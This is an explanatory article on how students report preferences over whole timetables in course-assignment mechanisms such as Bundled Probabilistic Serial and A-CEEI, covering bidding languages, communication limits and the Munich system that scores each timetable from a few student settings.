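# Ranking Packages from a Few Parameters: Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment

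## What is combinatorial assignment, and what must each participant report?

Combinatorial assignment is the problem of dividing indivisible items, without payments, among people who each want a set of them. The usual example is university course assignment, where seats in popular courses are scarce, each student needs several courses, and universities do not sell the seats. Hospitals face a similar problem when assigning shifts to nurses, as do airlines when assigning flights to crews. In *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets*, Kornbluth and Kushnir (2024) note that more than 6,500 undergraduate institutions in the United States assign schedules to nearly twenty million students every term.

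A computer science student in her second semester at the Technical University of Munich might take linear algebra, algorithms and software engineering. Each course has a lecture for hundreds of people and several tutor groups, which are weekly classes with a fixed time and around thirty seats. She needs one tutor group in each course, and she cares how they fit into her week. Because she commutes, she would like two in the morning and one after lunch on the same day. Groups on three different days would mean three trips, even if each met at a good hour.

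The university in Munich used to match students to tutor groups separately for each class, sometimes with different deadlines. Merting (2019) explains in the dissertation *Mechanism Design for Combinatorial Allocation Problems without Quasilinear Utilities* that a student who ranked the groups honestly in every class could be assigned two that met at the same hour. She could adjust her rankings to avoid a clash, but she then risked a worse result than the available seats allowed. The university needed a system in which students could express preferences over whole timetables.

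### Items, packages and preferences

The items in Munich are tutor groups, and the capacity of an item is its number of seats. A package is a set of items that one person receives together (many papers say "bundle"). A package is feasible if it breaks no rule. In Munich, a feasible package contains at most one tutor group per class and no two groups that overlap. The rules can differ from person to person. Budish, Cachon and colleagues built Course Match for the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, and described it in a 2017 paper of the same name. There, a student's feasible packages also depend on her prerequisites and the courses she has already taken. An assignment gives each person at most one feasible package, and it respects capacities if no item goes to more people than it has seats.

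Preferences over packages can be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal preference ranks the packages, while a cardinal preference gives each one a number that also shows how much better one package is than another. The distinction matters when the outcome depends on chance. *One-Sided Matching with Limited Complementarities* (Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra, 2014) gives the example of a person who values three packages at 6, 5 and 2. A coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 4 on average, while a 99 per cent chance of the middle package and a 1 per cent chance of the worst is worth 4.97. Someone who knew only the ranking could not tell which gamble this person would take.

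Adding up separate values for each item can fail to capture a person's preferences, even for very small timetables. Suppose linear algebra and algorithms each have a Monday group and a Thursday group, and a student wants both courses on the same day but does not mind which day. If a package's score is the sum of its groups' values, the Monday algorithms group must have a higher value than the Thursday one for two Monday groups to beat linear algebra on Monday with algorithms on Thursday. But the Thursday algorithms group must have the higher value for two Thursday groups to beat linear algebra on Thursday with algorithms on Monday, so no set of values can represent this student's preferences.

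Economists call two items complements when the pair is worth more than the items' separate values added together, and substitutes when it is worth less. The same two items can be complements for one person and substitutes for another. Budish and colleagues give the example of a course on entrepreneurship and one on venture capital. One student values each course highly and the pair at more than the sum, while another wants either course but not both.

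### What makes an assignment good

An assignment is Pareto efficient if no other feasible assignment would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. When an assignment is not Pareto efficient, students have a reason to trade seats among themselves afterwards.

An assignment is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's package to their own. This often can't be achieved with indivisible items. Merting's example has two people, a diamond and a rock. Whoever gets the rock envies the other, and the only way to prevent envy is to give nobody anything. Designers therefore often use a lottery and require only that nobody prefers another person's *chances* to their own before the draw.

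A mechanism is the procedure that turns reports into an assignment. It is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Participants then don't have to guess what everybody else will do, and the university can treat the reports as information about what students want.

These aims conflict. Budish (2008), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, summarises impossibility results showing that the only mechanisms for this problem that are both Pareto efficient and strategy-proof are dictatorships, in which people choose one after another and each takes everything they want from what remains. If two people may each take two objects from a set of two diamonds and two rocks, the first takes both diamonds and the second gets the rocks. A random turn order seems tolerable for single items, and school systems use it, but for packages it can leave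 one person with all the good things and the next with none.

### First-come first-served and its random cousin

Under first-come first-served registration (FCFS), the university opens a website at a set hour and each student reserves the best package still available. FCFS probably requires the least reporting of any mechanism. Merting, Bichler and Uzunoglu (2019), in the conference version of *Assigning Course Schedules*, note that it collects only one package from each participant. The student chooses from what is left, so she never has to report what she would have wanted in other circumstances.

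In Bundled Random Serial Dictatorship (BRSD), a computer makes that choice for each student. It puts the students in random order, goes down the list, and gives each one her highest-ranked package in which every item still has a seat. Each student must submit a ranking in advance because she does not know her place in the order or what will remain. The computer needs only her top entry if she comes first, but it may have to go far down her ranking if she comes last.

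BRSD is a dictatorship in which a student cannot improve her place in the order by lying. When her turn comes, the computer gives her the first available package on her list, so a false ranking can only hurt her. Merting proves that the result is also Pareto efficient, but it can be very unequal. If every course has one seat and every student's favourite package includes all the courses, the first student drawn gets every seat.

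FCFS works much the same way, except that login times replace the random draw. Hundreds of students log in at the same moment when registration opens, so who gets through first is close to luck. The longer working-paper version of *Assigning Course Schedules* (Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu, 2018) therefore uses repeated runs of BRSD to approximate FCFS when comparing FCFS with the mechanism Munich adopted. According to Kornbluth and Kushnir, many American universities also run something close to a serial dictatorship, in which students pick in order of seniority with random tie-breaking.

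### Bundled Probabilistic Serial

Munich adopted a mechanism called Bundled Probabilistic Serial (BPS). Nguyen and colleagues introduced it as Natural Probabilistic Serial, extending an older method for single items. Each person ranks packages with no ties, and BPS first produces a table showing how likely each person is to receive each package.

The procedure is usually described as people eating packages from time 0 to time 1. Everyone eats at the same speed, always from their highest-ranked package whose items are all still available. When an item runs out, every package containing it becomes unavailable, and anyone eating one of them moves to the next available package on their list. The time a person spends eating a package equals their probability of getting it.

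Two students both rank the package {a, P} above {b, P}. There is one seat in a, one in b and two in P. Both students start on {a, P}. Together they use seats in a at a rate of two per unit of time, so its single seat is gone at time 1/2. By then they have also used one of the two seats in P. Both then switch to {b, P}, and the seat in b and the remaining seat in P last until time 1. Each student has spent half the time on each package, and so receives each with probability 1/2.

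A program finds the time of the next switch by dividing each item's remaining capacity by the number of people now eating it and taking the smallest result. In the example, the first step is the smaller of 1/2 (for a) and 2/2 (for P). The BPS pseudocode in the 2018 working paper inverts this fraction to demand over capacity. Nobody in the example is eating b at first, so the printed formula gives a step of zero and time never advances. Merting's dissertation has the correct version.

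The university then has to turn these probabilities into actual timetables. In this example it can toss a coin to decide which student gets {a, P} and which gets {b, P}, but with packages this is not always possible. Suppose three students want {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} respectively and would accept nothing else, and each item has one seat. Under BPS, all three items run out at time 1/2, and each student has a 1/2 probability of getting her package. But any two of these packages share an item, so an assignment that respects capacities can give only one student her package. In any lottery over such assignments, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, whereas the BPS probabilities add up to 1.5.

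Nguyen and colleagues prove that any such table of probabilities can be achieved by a lottery over assignments in which no item exceeds its capacity by more than the maximum package size minus one. In the three-student case, that means at most one extra seat per item. One suitable lottery assigns packages to a single random student half the time and to a random pair the other half, and each pair overfills one item by one seat. For Munich's packages of three or four tutor groups, the worst case is two or three extra people in a room meant for about thirty.

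BPS is envy-free in terms of the chances students receive. Any package on a student's list forms a set with the packages she ranks above it. She eats only from this set while any package in it is available, and once none is, nobody else can eat from it either. Since everyone eats at the same speed, no other student can collect a larger total chance from the set than she does. After the draw, the student who got {b, P} may well envy the one who got {a, P}.

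That argument compares lotteries by stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another for a person if, for every package on their list, it offers at least as high a chance of that package or a better one, and for some package a strictly higher chance. Many pairs of lotteries cannot be compared this way. In an example of Merting's, a student prefers course A to course B. One lottery gives her A with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, while the other gives her A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. The first gives her a higher chance of A, but the second gives her a higher chance of getting a course. Which lottery she should prefer depends on how much more she likes A than B, which a ranking does not include.

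Nguyen and colleagues show that BPS is weakly strategy-proof, meaning that no misreport can give a person a lottery that dominates the one they get from honesty. Full strategy-proofness would require the honest lottery to be at least as good at every point on the list, so that lying could not benefit a person with any set of values consistent with the ranking. Under the weak version, a lie may still lead to a lottery that is incomparable to the honest one, and a person with certain cardinal values could prefer it. Nguyen and colleagues also show that the possible gain from lying approaches zero as the market grows.

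### A-CEEI

Wharton uses a refinement of the approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), a mechanism Budish introduced in the 2008 paper. Students report their rankings of packages. The mechanism gives each student a budget of artificial money that has no use outside the system, with tiny random differences between budgets. A computer then searches for a price for each course, and each student receives the highest-ranked package she can afford.

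Budgets differ slightly so that prices can separate students who want the same seat. If two students have exactly 100 tokens each and both want the last seat in a course above all else, both can buy it at a price of 100 or less, and neither can at a higher price. With budgets of 100 and 101, only the student with 101 tokens can buy it at a price of 100.5.

Even so, prices that match demand to supply exactly may not exist, which is why the mechanism's name includes "approximate". To measure the error, Budish takes the number of seats by which each course is over or under capacity, squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. Empty seats in a course priced at zero do not count. There are always prices that keep this error to at most the square root of kM/2, where k is the largest number of courses a student may take and M is the number of courses on offer. At Harvard Business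 School, k = 5 and M = 50, so the bound is about 11. That could be eleven seats in one course or three seats in each of thirteen, out of about 4,500 seats assigned in a semester. The bound does not grow with the number of students. Wharton could not overfill its classrooms, so Budish and colleagues added a stage that removes the excess and another that fills seats left empty.

A-CEEI makes different compromises from BPS. It bounds envy in the final allocation, so if one student envies another's schedule, removing some single course from that schedule ends the envy. It is efficient with respect to the seats it hands out. It is not strictly strategy-proof, since a student's report has some effect on prices, but one student among 1,700 can hardly move them. Azevedo and Budish (2016) call this kind of property *strategy-proofness in the large*, meaning that a person who takes the prices as given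 can do no better than to report honestly.

A-CEEI needs every student's ranking in the computer because its price search involves too many questions to put to students one by one. The program tries a set of prices, works out what every student would buy, and adjusts the prices. At Wharton, each trial requires finding the best affordable package for each of roughly 1,700 students, and Budish and colleagues estimate that a full run involves about 4.25 billion of these small problems. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) reports that, on real data, the search is much faster when it moves all prices together than when it also changes some prices individually, as an earlier method did.

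### How long the ranking is

BRSD, BPS and A-CEEI all take a ranking of packages as input, in principle a complete one. In any single run, BPS uses only a small part of that ranking. A student changes packages only when an item runs out, so, as Merting observes, she can have a positive chance at no more packages than there are items. In Munich that would be a few dozen at most. Which packages these are depends on what everyone else reports, so nobody can identify them before she submits her ranking.

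In the summer term of 2017, computer science students in Munich could choose from ten tutor groups in one class and 24 in each of the other two. They had at most 10 · 24 · 24 = 5,760 possible packages, since some of these combinations clash. Information systems students, who took operations research instead of linear algebra, had up to 5,184.

The next winter there were four classes, and Bichler and colleagues put the number of packages for a computer science student at more than 700,000. This figure is uncertain because they calculate it from classes with 22, 25, 26 and 52 groups, but elsewhere in the paper they say the four classes had 66 groups in total, which would allow at most about 74,000 packages. By the first count, a student had more than 120 times as many packages as in the summer, and by the second, at most about thirteen times as many.

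Wharton's numbers are even larger, because students there choose which courses to take as well as when. Wharton offers up to 350 courses in a semester, counting each section separately, and students generally take four or five. There are about 615 million ways to pick four courses out of 350, and more than 42 billion ways to pick five. Clashes, prerequisites and duplicate sections rule out many of these, but a single student may still have hundreds of millions of possible schedules. In the theory of A-CEEI, each student reports a ranking of all the schedules open to her.

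## Why is listing packages one by one unworkable?

In the summer of 2017, a computer science student in Munich who ranked her timetables by hand would have had up to 5,760 to rank. At five seconds each, that takes eight hours. For the next winter, Bichler and colleagues had a list of 20,845 different packages, which would take 29 hours at the same pace. They count more than 700,000 packages as possible for one student, and ranking all of those would take 40 days nonstop. A Wharton student with 100 million possible schedules would need almost sixteen years.

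A reporting language is the set of statements a participant can make to a mechanism about her preferences. It is enumerative if she has to rank or value each package separately. Auction researchers call the standard enumerative language XOR, short for "exclusive or". *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) defines it as follows. A bidder submits a list of packages with a value for each, and any set of items is worth as much as the most valuable listed package it contains. She wins at most one listed package. The counterpart in an assignment without money is a ranked list of packages.

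A bidder can express any preference in XOR, because every package can have its own entry. But a simple preference may take as many entries as a complicated one. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* gives the example of a bidder who values each item at 1 whatever else she wins. She could describe this with one number per item, but in XOR she needs an entry for every possible package. With thirty items, that means more than a billion entries.

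### Shorter languages

Auction researchers have designed several languages in which bidders can describe common preferences more briefly, usually by ruling out some others.

| Language | What a participant reports | Quick to express | Impossible to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | A value for each package | Interest in a few packages | Nothing |
| Additive | A value for each item | Items wanted independently of each other | Complements and substitutes |
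| OR | Values for some packages, several of which she may win if they don't overlap | Complements | Substitutes |
| Pairwise | A value for each item, plus adjustments for some pairs | Two items that help or spoil each other | Effects that depend on three or more items |
| Tree-based | Values for packages on a tree drawn up by the auctioneer | Packages on the tree | Packages that cut across its branches |
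| Domain-specific | Choices suited to one kind of item | Patterns the designer expected | Patterns the designer left out |

An OR bid is a set of offers treated as if each came from a different bidder. Someone who wants a left and a right sock can make one offer for the pair. But someone who wants just one T-shirt, red or green, can't offer $10 for each without also offering $20 for both. Nisan notes that OR bids can represent all preferences without substitutes, and only those.

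Combining OR and XOR helps, but the order matters. Suppose half the items are red and half are blue, and a bidder wants as many as possible of one colour, no matter which. She can bid on "any of the reds, or else any of the blues" with one entry per item. If she has to use XOR lists joined by OR instead, she needs an entry for every set of reds and every set of blues, or about two million entries for forty items. A student who wants all her classes on one day, and doesn't mind which day, has a similar preference. But for a bidder who wants any items up to a fixed number, XOR lists joined by OR are short, while OR lists joined by XOR can be exponentially long.

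Nisan favours a language in which bidders can add phantom items to their bids. If a bidder puts the same phantom item in two bids, they can't both win because they overlap, so she can express substitutes using OR alone. She can also say fairly briefly anything she could say briefly in either of the combined languages. But she still has no short way to express "any fifteen of these thirty items, and nothing for fewer", because she would need an entry for each of the 155 million ways to choose fifteen.

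In the extreme case, Nisan imagines bidders submitting computer programs that calculate the value of any package. Bidders could then describe any reasonable preference briefly, but he sees no hope of an algorithm that could allocate items sensibly from arbitrary programs. Munich uses a restricted version in which the university writes the program and students supply a few settings. Because there are thousands of packages rather than billions, a computer can score each one and give BPS an ordinary ranked list.

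Wharton uses a pairwise language, in which students report values for courses and adjustments for pairs of courses. Suppose a student needs three particular courses for a certificate and has no use for only one or two of them. Each course alone and each pair is worth 0 to her, so all her values and adjustments for them must be 0. The total for all three is then also 0, however much she wants the certificate. In XOR she would need only one entry. Pairwise reports can also be long. For the Munich timetables of summer 2017, a student would have had 58 tutor groups to value and 1,056 pairs of groups from different classes to consider adjusting.

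The US Federal Communications Commission, which sells radio spectrum licences, has used a tree-based language called hierarchical package bidding. Goeree and Holt designed a simple pricing mechanism for it in *Hierarchical package bidding*. The auctioneer might group single licences into regions and regions into a nationwide package. With thirty licences, such a tree has at most 29 larger packages, and a computer can find the winning bids quickly. But the tree may not fit what bidders want, as Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Package Bidding*. A company that needs two neighbouring licences on opposite sides of a regional border has to bid for them separately and may pay for one that is of little use without the other.

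Boutilier and Hoos's *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions* describes a language in which bidders write logical formulas and attach prices to parts of them. In such a language, a student could assign one value to getting any algorithms group and any linear algebra group, and extra value to having both on Monday. Many preferences that follow a pattern then have short descriptions, and the language can still express the others.

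### Why a better interface doesn't remove the problem

Each of these languages can express some preferences only at great length or not at all. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that no system that asks questions and stops once it has enough information can avoid this problem for unrestricted preferences, at least when the aim is to maximise total value.

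Their model has a set of indivisible items and people who each know only their own valuation, which gives every package a value in money. People can pay each other, so an allocation is efficient if it maximizes the sum of everyone's values. They may communicate in any number of rounds, and they always answer honestly. By the theorem, any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation of L items requires at least 2^L − 1 numbers to be communicated in the worst case, as many as one person would need to state her value for every package.

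The proof needs only two people, Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann values each set S of items at v(S), and Ben values S at v(everything) minus v(the items outside S). However they divide the items, their values add up to v(everything), so all divisions are equally good.

Now take another valuation u and its mirror image. Suppose Ann and Ben would have the same conversation, ending in the same division, whether Ann had v and Ben had its mirror image, or Ann had u and Ben had its mirror image. What each of them says depends only on their own valuation and what they have heard, so the conversation would also be the same if Ann had v and Ben had the mirror image of u, or if Ann had u and Ben had the mirror image of v. The division they reach must be the best one in both of these mixed cases.

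If Ann gets the set S, the total value is u(everything) + [v(S) − u(S)] in one mixed case and v(everything) − [v(S) − u(S)] in the other. The agreed division must therefore make v(S) − u(S) both as large and as small as possible, so the difference must be the same for every set. Both valuations give the empty set a value of 0, so the difference is always 0 and v and u are the same valuation. Any two different valuations must lead to different conversations, so the conversation identifies Ann's valuation completely.

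Accepting a somewhat worse allocation doesn't help much. With two people, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder achieves at least half the maximum possible value. Nisan and Segal show that any procedure guaranteed to do better must transmit at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half the items, which is about 155 million bits for thirty items.

The proof also applies to sliders, drag-and-drop lists and follow-up questions. A better interface can make each answer easier to give, but if it collects too few answers, it will choose the wrong allocation for some preferences. Knowing something about preferences in advance can reduce the communication needed. For example, if all bidders' preferences satisfy a strong form of substitutability, a procedure based on one price per item finds an efficient allocation with a manageable amount of communication. But if we know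 only that each extra item adds less value than the one before, exact efficiency still requires exponential communication.

Some cases are also much easier than the worst case. Blum and colleagues describe a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if any item were missing, and a rival who would pay at most $50 even for the complete set. The auctioneer can give the whole set to the collector without learning anything else. Query-based elicitation takes advantage of such cases by asking only about packages that could affect the result.

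The theorem doesn't apply directly to Munich, because the university isn't trying to maximise a sum of money values. If students choose timetables in turn, the result is Pareto efficient and each student names only one of 5,760 packages, which takes about 13 bits. A mechanism such as BPS divides chances more fairly, but it requires the long report when students must submit their rankings before anyone knows which packages will matter.

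### How many rankings can a few settings produce?

A student ranking 5,760 packages has 5,760 choices for first place, 5,759 for second and so on, so there are 5760! possible strict rankings. The answer to a yes-or-no question is one bit, and it can at best halve the number of rankings that remain possible. Identifying one ranking therefore takes log₂(5760!) ≈ 63,650 bits.

The same number limits how quickly a student can sort her packages by answering comparison queries, which ask which of two packages she prefers. If nothing is known about her preferences, she may need at least 63,650 answers, which would take 88 hours at five seconds each. The eight-hour estimate assumes that she can correctly place each timetable among thousands of others at a glance.

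The settings in Munich carry roughly 150 bits. Students mark whether they are available for each of 125 half-hour slots in the week, which gives 125 bits. They also weight the five days on a five-level scale, which adds just under 12 bits, and choose two minimum break lengths, which add a few bits each. Each combination of settings produces one ranking, so students can get at most about 2^150 different rankings. That number has 46 digits, while 5760!, the number of possible rankings, has more than 19,000. Changing the formula would change which rankings students can get, but it couldn't raise this limit. To make every ranking possible, the university would need more than 27,000 five-level sliders.

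Hardly any of the 5760! rankings resemble what a real student wants, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. A random ranking might put three classes in a row on Tuesday first and the same three classes half an hour later 4,000th, behind hundreds of timetables spread across three days. If a student dislikes commuting, a short description of her week is enough to predict roughly how she would rank thousands of packages. The 150 bits are enough if the university has correctly anticipated the patterns in students' preferences, but no combination of settings can express a preference for something the formula leaves out, such as being in the same group as a friend.

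Often only the top of the ranking matters. Listing the best ten of 5,760 packages in order takes about 125 bits, and listing the best thirty takes about 375. The Munich settings can therefore hold about as much information as an ordered top ten, although they can't produce every top ten a student might want. Bichler and colleagues report that in the winter of 2017–18, 89 per cent of students could expect one of the ten highest packages in their submitted rankings. In the previous summer the figure was 73 per cent, and almost all the students who received anything got a package from their top 100. These figures measure how far down the submitted rankings BPS had to go, not how accurately the rankings reflected students' preferences.

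### What bidders leave out

Evidence from auctions suggests that asking students to list only their ten or twenty favourite packages could lead to worse assignments. When bidders report only a few of the packages they would accept, the auction software treats the others as worthless to them, so it may reject a combination of packages that would have suited everyone better. This loss is called the missing bids problem.

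The problem occurs even when a lot of money is at stake. In the final sealed-bid round of the 2013 British spectrum auction, bidders could have bid on 750 packages but bid on only 8 to 62. In *Spectrum Auction Design*, Bichler, Goeree and colleagues think it unlikely that all the other packages were worth nothing to the bidders. Auctioneers sometimes make the problem worse by capping each bidder at a few hundred bids, because otherwise the computer may be unable to work out who has won. Procurement auctions can be harder still, since suppliers may have to bid on different quantities as well as different combinations. *Compact bidding languages and supplier selection for markets with economies of scale* (2011) argues that buyers can't expect suppliers to list enough bids even in small auctions of this kind.

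Researchers don't know what the missing packages in a real auction were worth, but in a laboratory they can assign the values and calculate the best possible allocation. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler did this for auctions with more than ten items in *On the Impact of Package Selection in Combinatorial Auctions* (2017), which reports experiments they first published in 2012. They compared three formats: hierarchical package bidding, a clock auction in which the prices of items in excess demand rise from round to round, and an auction in which a computer derives item prices from the bids so far. They varied whether licences gained value from a bidder's total holdings or only from neighbouring licences. Their software recorded which packages bidders evaluated and which they bid on.

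Bidders typically bid on only six to ten packages, whatever the auction format. Most chose a few packages early and kept to them. This narrow selection accounted for more of the lost value than the auction rules or the bidders' strategies did. Jacob and colleagues, reporting on the same group's experiments with hierarchical bidding, add that most bidders failed to examine new packages even though they had enough time and could have earned more money if they had. Giving students another week to fill in their lists may therefore not improve the lists much.

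A short list is harmless if it contains the right packages. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom show in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* that an auction reaches an efficient result if bidders bid aggressively on the packages relevant to efficiency and the losers bid up to their limits. But as with BPS, the relevant packages depend on what everybody else wants.

Bichler and colleagues' spectrum experiment tested whether a more compact bidding language would help. Four bidders competed for 24 licences, divided into four bands of six. Licences within a band were interchangeable, so a package was defined by how many it included from each band, from zero to six. That gives 7^4 − 1 = 2,400 non-empty packages. Licences in the same band were also complements. If one was worth 100, two were worth 320 and three were worth 450. Some groups used XOR and could bid on any package. Others used the compact language,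 which only allowed bids on two, four or six licences within a single band. This gave each bidder twelve possible bids, of which they could win at most one per band.

In the sealed-bid auctions, bidders had 20 to 25 minutes and could ask for more. Those using XOR bid on about 58 packages each on average, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Across auction formats and payment rules, groups using XOR achieved 88.6 to 91.8 per cent of the possible value, compared with 94.3 to 97.3 per cent for groups using the compact language. In a regression that accounts for format and payment rule, the loss from XOR was 7.3 percentage points. Part of this loss came from the 1.3 to 5.2 per cent of licences that went unsold in the XOR auctions. The compact-language auctions sold every licence.

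These bidders had an easier task than most people who rank packages, because they could look up each package's value in a spreadsheet, yet they still left out thousands of packages. But the experiment also favoured the compact language, because licences were complements only within a band, as the language assumes, and bidders knew this. The experiment doesn't show how much value the language would lose if licences in different bands were also complements. An older auction design that allowed no package bids did best, with 98.5 per cent of the possible value, although its bidders risked winning only part of the combination they wanted.

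### What a short list costs a student

An auction bidder who leaves a package off the list may miss a profit, but a student who leaves one off in a course assignment may end up with no timetable, even when seats she would have accepted are free.

This can happen in the small BPS example with one seat in a, one in b and two in P. Both students prefer {a, P} to {b, P}, but suppose one lists only {a, P}. They share the seat in a until it runs out at time 1/2. The student with the complete list then moves on to {b, P}, while the other has nothing left to eat and so has a one-half chance of getting no package. If she gets none, a seat in b and a seat in P stay empty, although she would have taken them. By her true preferences, she would rather have the other student's chances, so the result is no longer envy-free.

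BRSD has the same weakness. If all the packages on a student's list are gone when her turn comes, she gets nothing, even if other packages are still available. She can never gain under BRSD by leaving out an acceptable package or making any other false report. A university can place the remaining students by hand afterwards, but it has to guess what they want or ask them again.

Ten entries can offer less protection than they seem to, because packages overlap. In Munich in the summer of 2017, each algorithms group belonged to as many as 240 of a computer science student's packages. If her ten favourite timetables all include the algorithms group on Monday at ten, she loses all ten when that group fills up, and adding twenty more with the same group wouldn't help. She needs fallbacks on other days and at less popular hours, but she may never look at them if she chooses packages the way the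 bidders in the laboratory did.

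## How did Munich rank every timetable from a few settings?

In Munich, a program finds the timetables open to each student, scores them using her settings and sorts them from highest to lowest, so she doesn't have to write the list herself. The university first ran this system for tutor groups in 2017. According to *Randomized Scheduling Mechanisms* (2021), it has since adopted the system permanently, for more than 1,700 students a year.

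The method works only if students want broadly similar things. Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu explain in *Matching with Bundle Preferences* (2019) that different hours suit different students, but a few parameters can describe how students would like their tutor groups arranged within those hours. So each student reports the hours that suit her, and the university supplies most of the other information needed to rank her timetables.

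### What the student enters

A student first ticks the classes in which she needs a tutor group and the lectures she plans to attend. The system doesn't assign seats in lectures, but it won't offer her a tutor group that overlaps with a lecture she has ticked. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) instructions for students, *manual students bundle matching*, she can untick a lecture she doesn't want to attend. This makes more tutor groups available, but it also changes the scores, because the program counts ticked lectures as time in class.

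The next screen shows a grid of the week, from 8 am to 8:30 pm in half-hour steps. Lectures appear in orange and tutor groups in other colours. The student marks the times when she could attend a tutor group.

These marks are hard limits. Suppose a student works on Tuesdays and Thursdays and leaves both days blank. If each class spreads its groups evenly over the week, she keeps three-fifths of the groups in each of her three classes, which leaves about 22 per cent of the packages, or roughly 1,240 out of 5,760. If all of those fill up, the mechanism can't give her a package with a Tuesday class, even if she could have swapped a shift at work.

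She then gives each day a weight from 1 to 5, with 5 for the days she would most like to have classes. Giving Friday a weight of 1 moves Friday packages down her list but, unlike leaving the day blank, keeps them on it as a fallback.

Finally, she can set a minimum gap between events (15 minutes by default) and a minimum length for a lunch break between 11 am and 2 pm. TUM also lists a setting that isn't in the research papers, a maximum number of courses per day, including lectures. Some of these options may be unavailable in a given term.

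Merting reports the settings of four sample students from the winter term of 2017–18, when students needed groups in four classes. A dash means the student could not come in that day.

| Student | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Feasible packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8,503 |
| 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 2 | – | 4,120 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | – | 4,425 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12,370 |

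Three of the four gave the top weight to more than one day. Even the student who could come in on only three days had more than 4,000 packages left, so the hard limits alone don't make the list short enough to rank by hand.

### Finding the timetables that fit

The next step is a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of several choices, a list of options for each, and rules about which options can go together. Here, each class is a choice, and the options are the tutor groups that meet within the student's marked hours and don't overlap with her lectures. The rules exclude packages with clashes, breaks shorter than her minimum, or more than ten hours on campus in a day.

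A program can solve this by picking a linear algebra group, then an algorithms group that fits with it, then a software engineering group that fits with both. Whenever it runs out of groups that fit, it goes back a step and tries the next option. There are at most 5,760 combinations, so an ordinary computer can also check them all.

The ranking depends on the class times that course organisers enter. TUM asks them for exact times, such as 11:15 to 12:45 rather than 11:00 to 13:00. Two neighbouring classes entered as 11:00 to 13:00 and 13:00 to 15:00 have no gap between them, so the standard 15-minute minimum rules out every package that contains both. With exact times, the gap is half an hour. When organisers enter rounded times anyway, the university asks to adjust them automatically. After the assignment, tutors can keep the adjusted times or agree on others with their students. If they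 agree on others, the program has scored a slightly different timetable from the one the students attend.

In the winter of 2017–18 the system generated 200 packages in advance for each student and produced more only if the mechanism needed them. Those 200 were less than 5 per cent of the packages open to any of the four sample students. The server handled this load easily, so the university raised the number to 400 the following winter. BPS uses few of the packages on a student's list, but it may have to skip many that include a group that is already full.

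### The score

The program scores each weekday separately and adds up the five results. For a day on campus, Merting gives this formula:

daily score = (w/sp · f(sp) + br) · prio

Here, w is the number of hours the student spends in class that day, including lectures, sp is the number of hours she spends at the university, and prio is the weight she gave the day. The designers fixed the other two quantities in advance: f(sp), the points for the length of the day, and br, the points for the lunch break.

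| Hours on campus | f(sp) | Lunch break | br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 1 | Under 30 minutes | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 30 to 45 minutes | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | 45 to 60 minutes | 1.5 |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | 60 to 75 minutes | 2 |
| 8 to 10 | 2 | Longer | A low number |

A day without any classes gets a fixed 30 points, whatever its weight.

The fraction w/sp is the share of a student's time on campus that she spends in class. It is 1 on a day without breaks and 1/2 on a day when she spends as much time waiting as in class. The program multiplies this share by f(sp), adds the lunch points, and multiplies the sum by the day's weight.

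A day on campus can score at most 27.5. To get that score, a student needs seven hours of class and an hour's lunch on a day of weight 5. She is then on campus for eight hours, so f(sp) is 4, and the score is (7/8 · 4 + 2) · 5 = 27.5. Three two-hour tutor groups add up to six hours, so she can reach the maximum only if she also has a lecture that day.

Another 15-minute gap between two of her classes would make that day eight and a quarter hours long. Because f(sp) falls from 4 to 2 once a day passes eight hours, the score would drop to (7/8.25 · 2 + 2) · 5, or about 18.5. The gap would lower her score by nine points, almost as much as the ten she would lose if she got no lunch points.

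Anyone reproducing the rule should use the dissertation's version, because the 2018 working paper misprints one step of f. It gives six points for up to three hours instead of three points for up to six hours.

### Three tutor groups, four timetables

Suppose a student needs three tutor groups of two hours each, has no lectures and sets no minimum breaks. Four of her possible timetables would score as follows.

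| Timetable | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One day of weight 5, with an hour's lunch | (6/7 · 4 + 2) · 5 + 4 · 30 | 147.1 |
| One day of weight 1, with an hour's lunch | (6/7 · 4 + 2) · 1 + 4 · 30 | 125.4 |
| Two days of weight 5, back to back, no lunch | (4/4 · 2) · 5 + (2/2 · 1) · 5 + 3 · 30 | 105 |
| Three days of weight 5 | 3 · (2/2 · 1) · 5 + 2 · 30 | 75 |

The first is the timetable that the commuting student in the opening example wanted, with two groups in the morning and one after lunch.

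A student may want linear algebra and algorithms on the same day but not mind which day. The formula can represent this preference, unlike separate values for each tutor group. If she gives every day a weight of 5, two back-to-back groups score 130 on any day, while two groups on different days score 100. She doesn't have to report anything about the pair because the formula already favours classes on the same day.

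Most of the differences in the table come from the free days. A day off is worth 30 points and a day on campus at most 27.5, so each additional day on campus lowers the score. With three two-hour groups and no lectures, a one-day timetable scores at least 121, even if that day has a weight of 1 and she is there for ten hours. The best two-day timetable scores 117. The day weights can therefore affect which single day ranks first, but they can't put a two-day timetable above a one-day timetable.

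With four classes, as in the winter term, the weights can change the order. Four two-hour groups and an hour's lunch take nine hours, which is past the point where f(sp) falls to 2. This timetable scores about 139 on a day of weight 5 and about 131 on a day of weight 3. Splitting the groups evenly over two days of weight 5, with an hour's lunch between the groups each day, scores 134, which falls between the two. Removing the lunch break can also raise the score slightly, since eight hours of class without a break score 140 on a day of weight 5.

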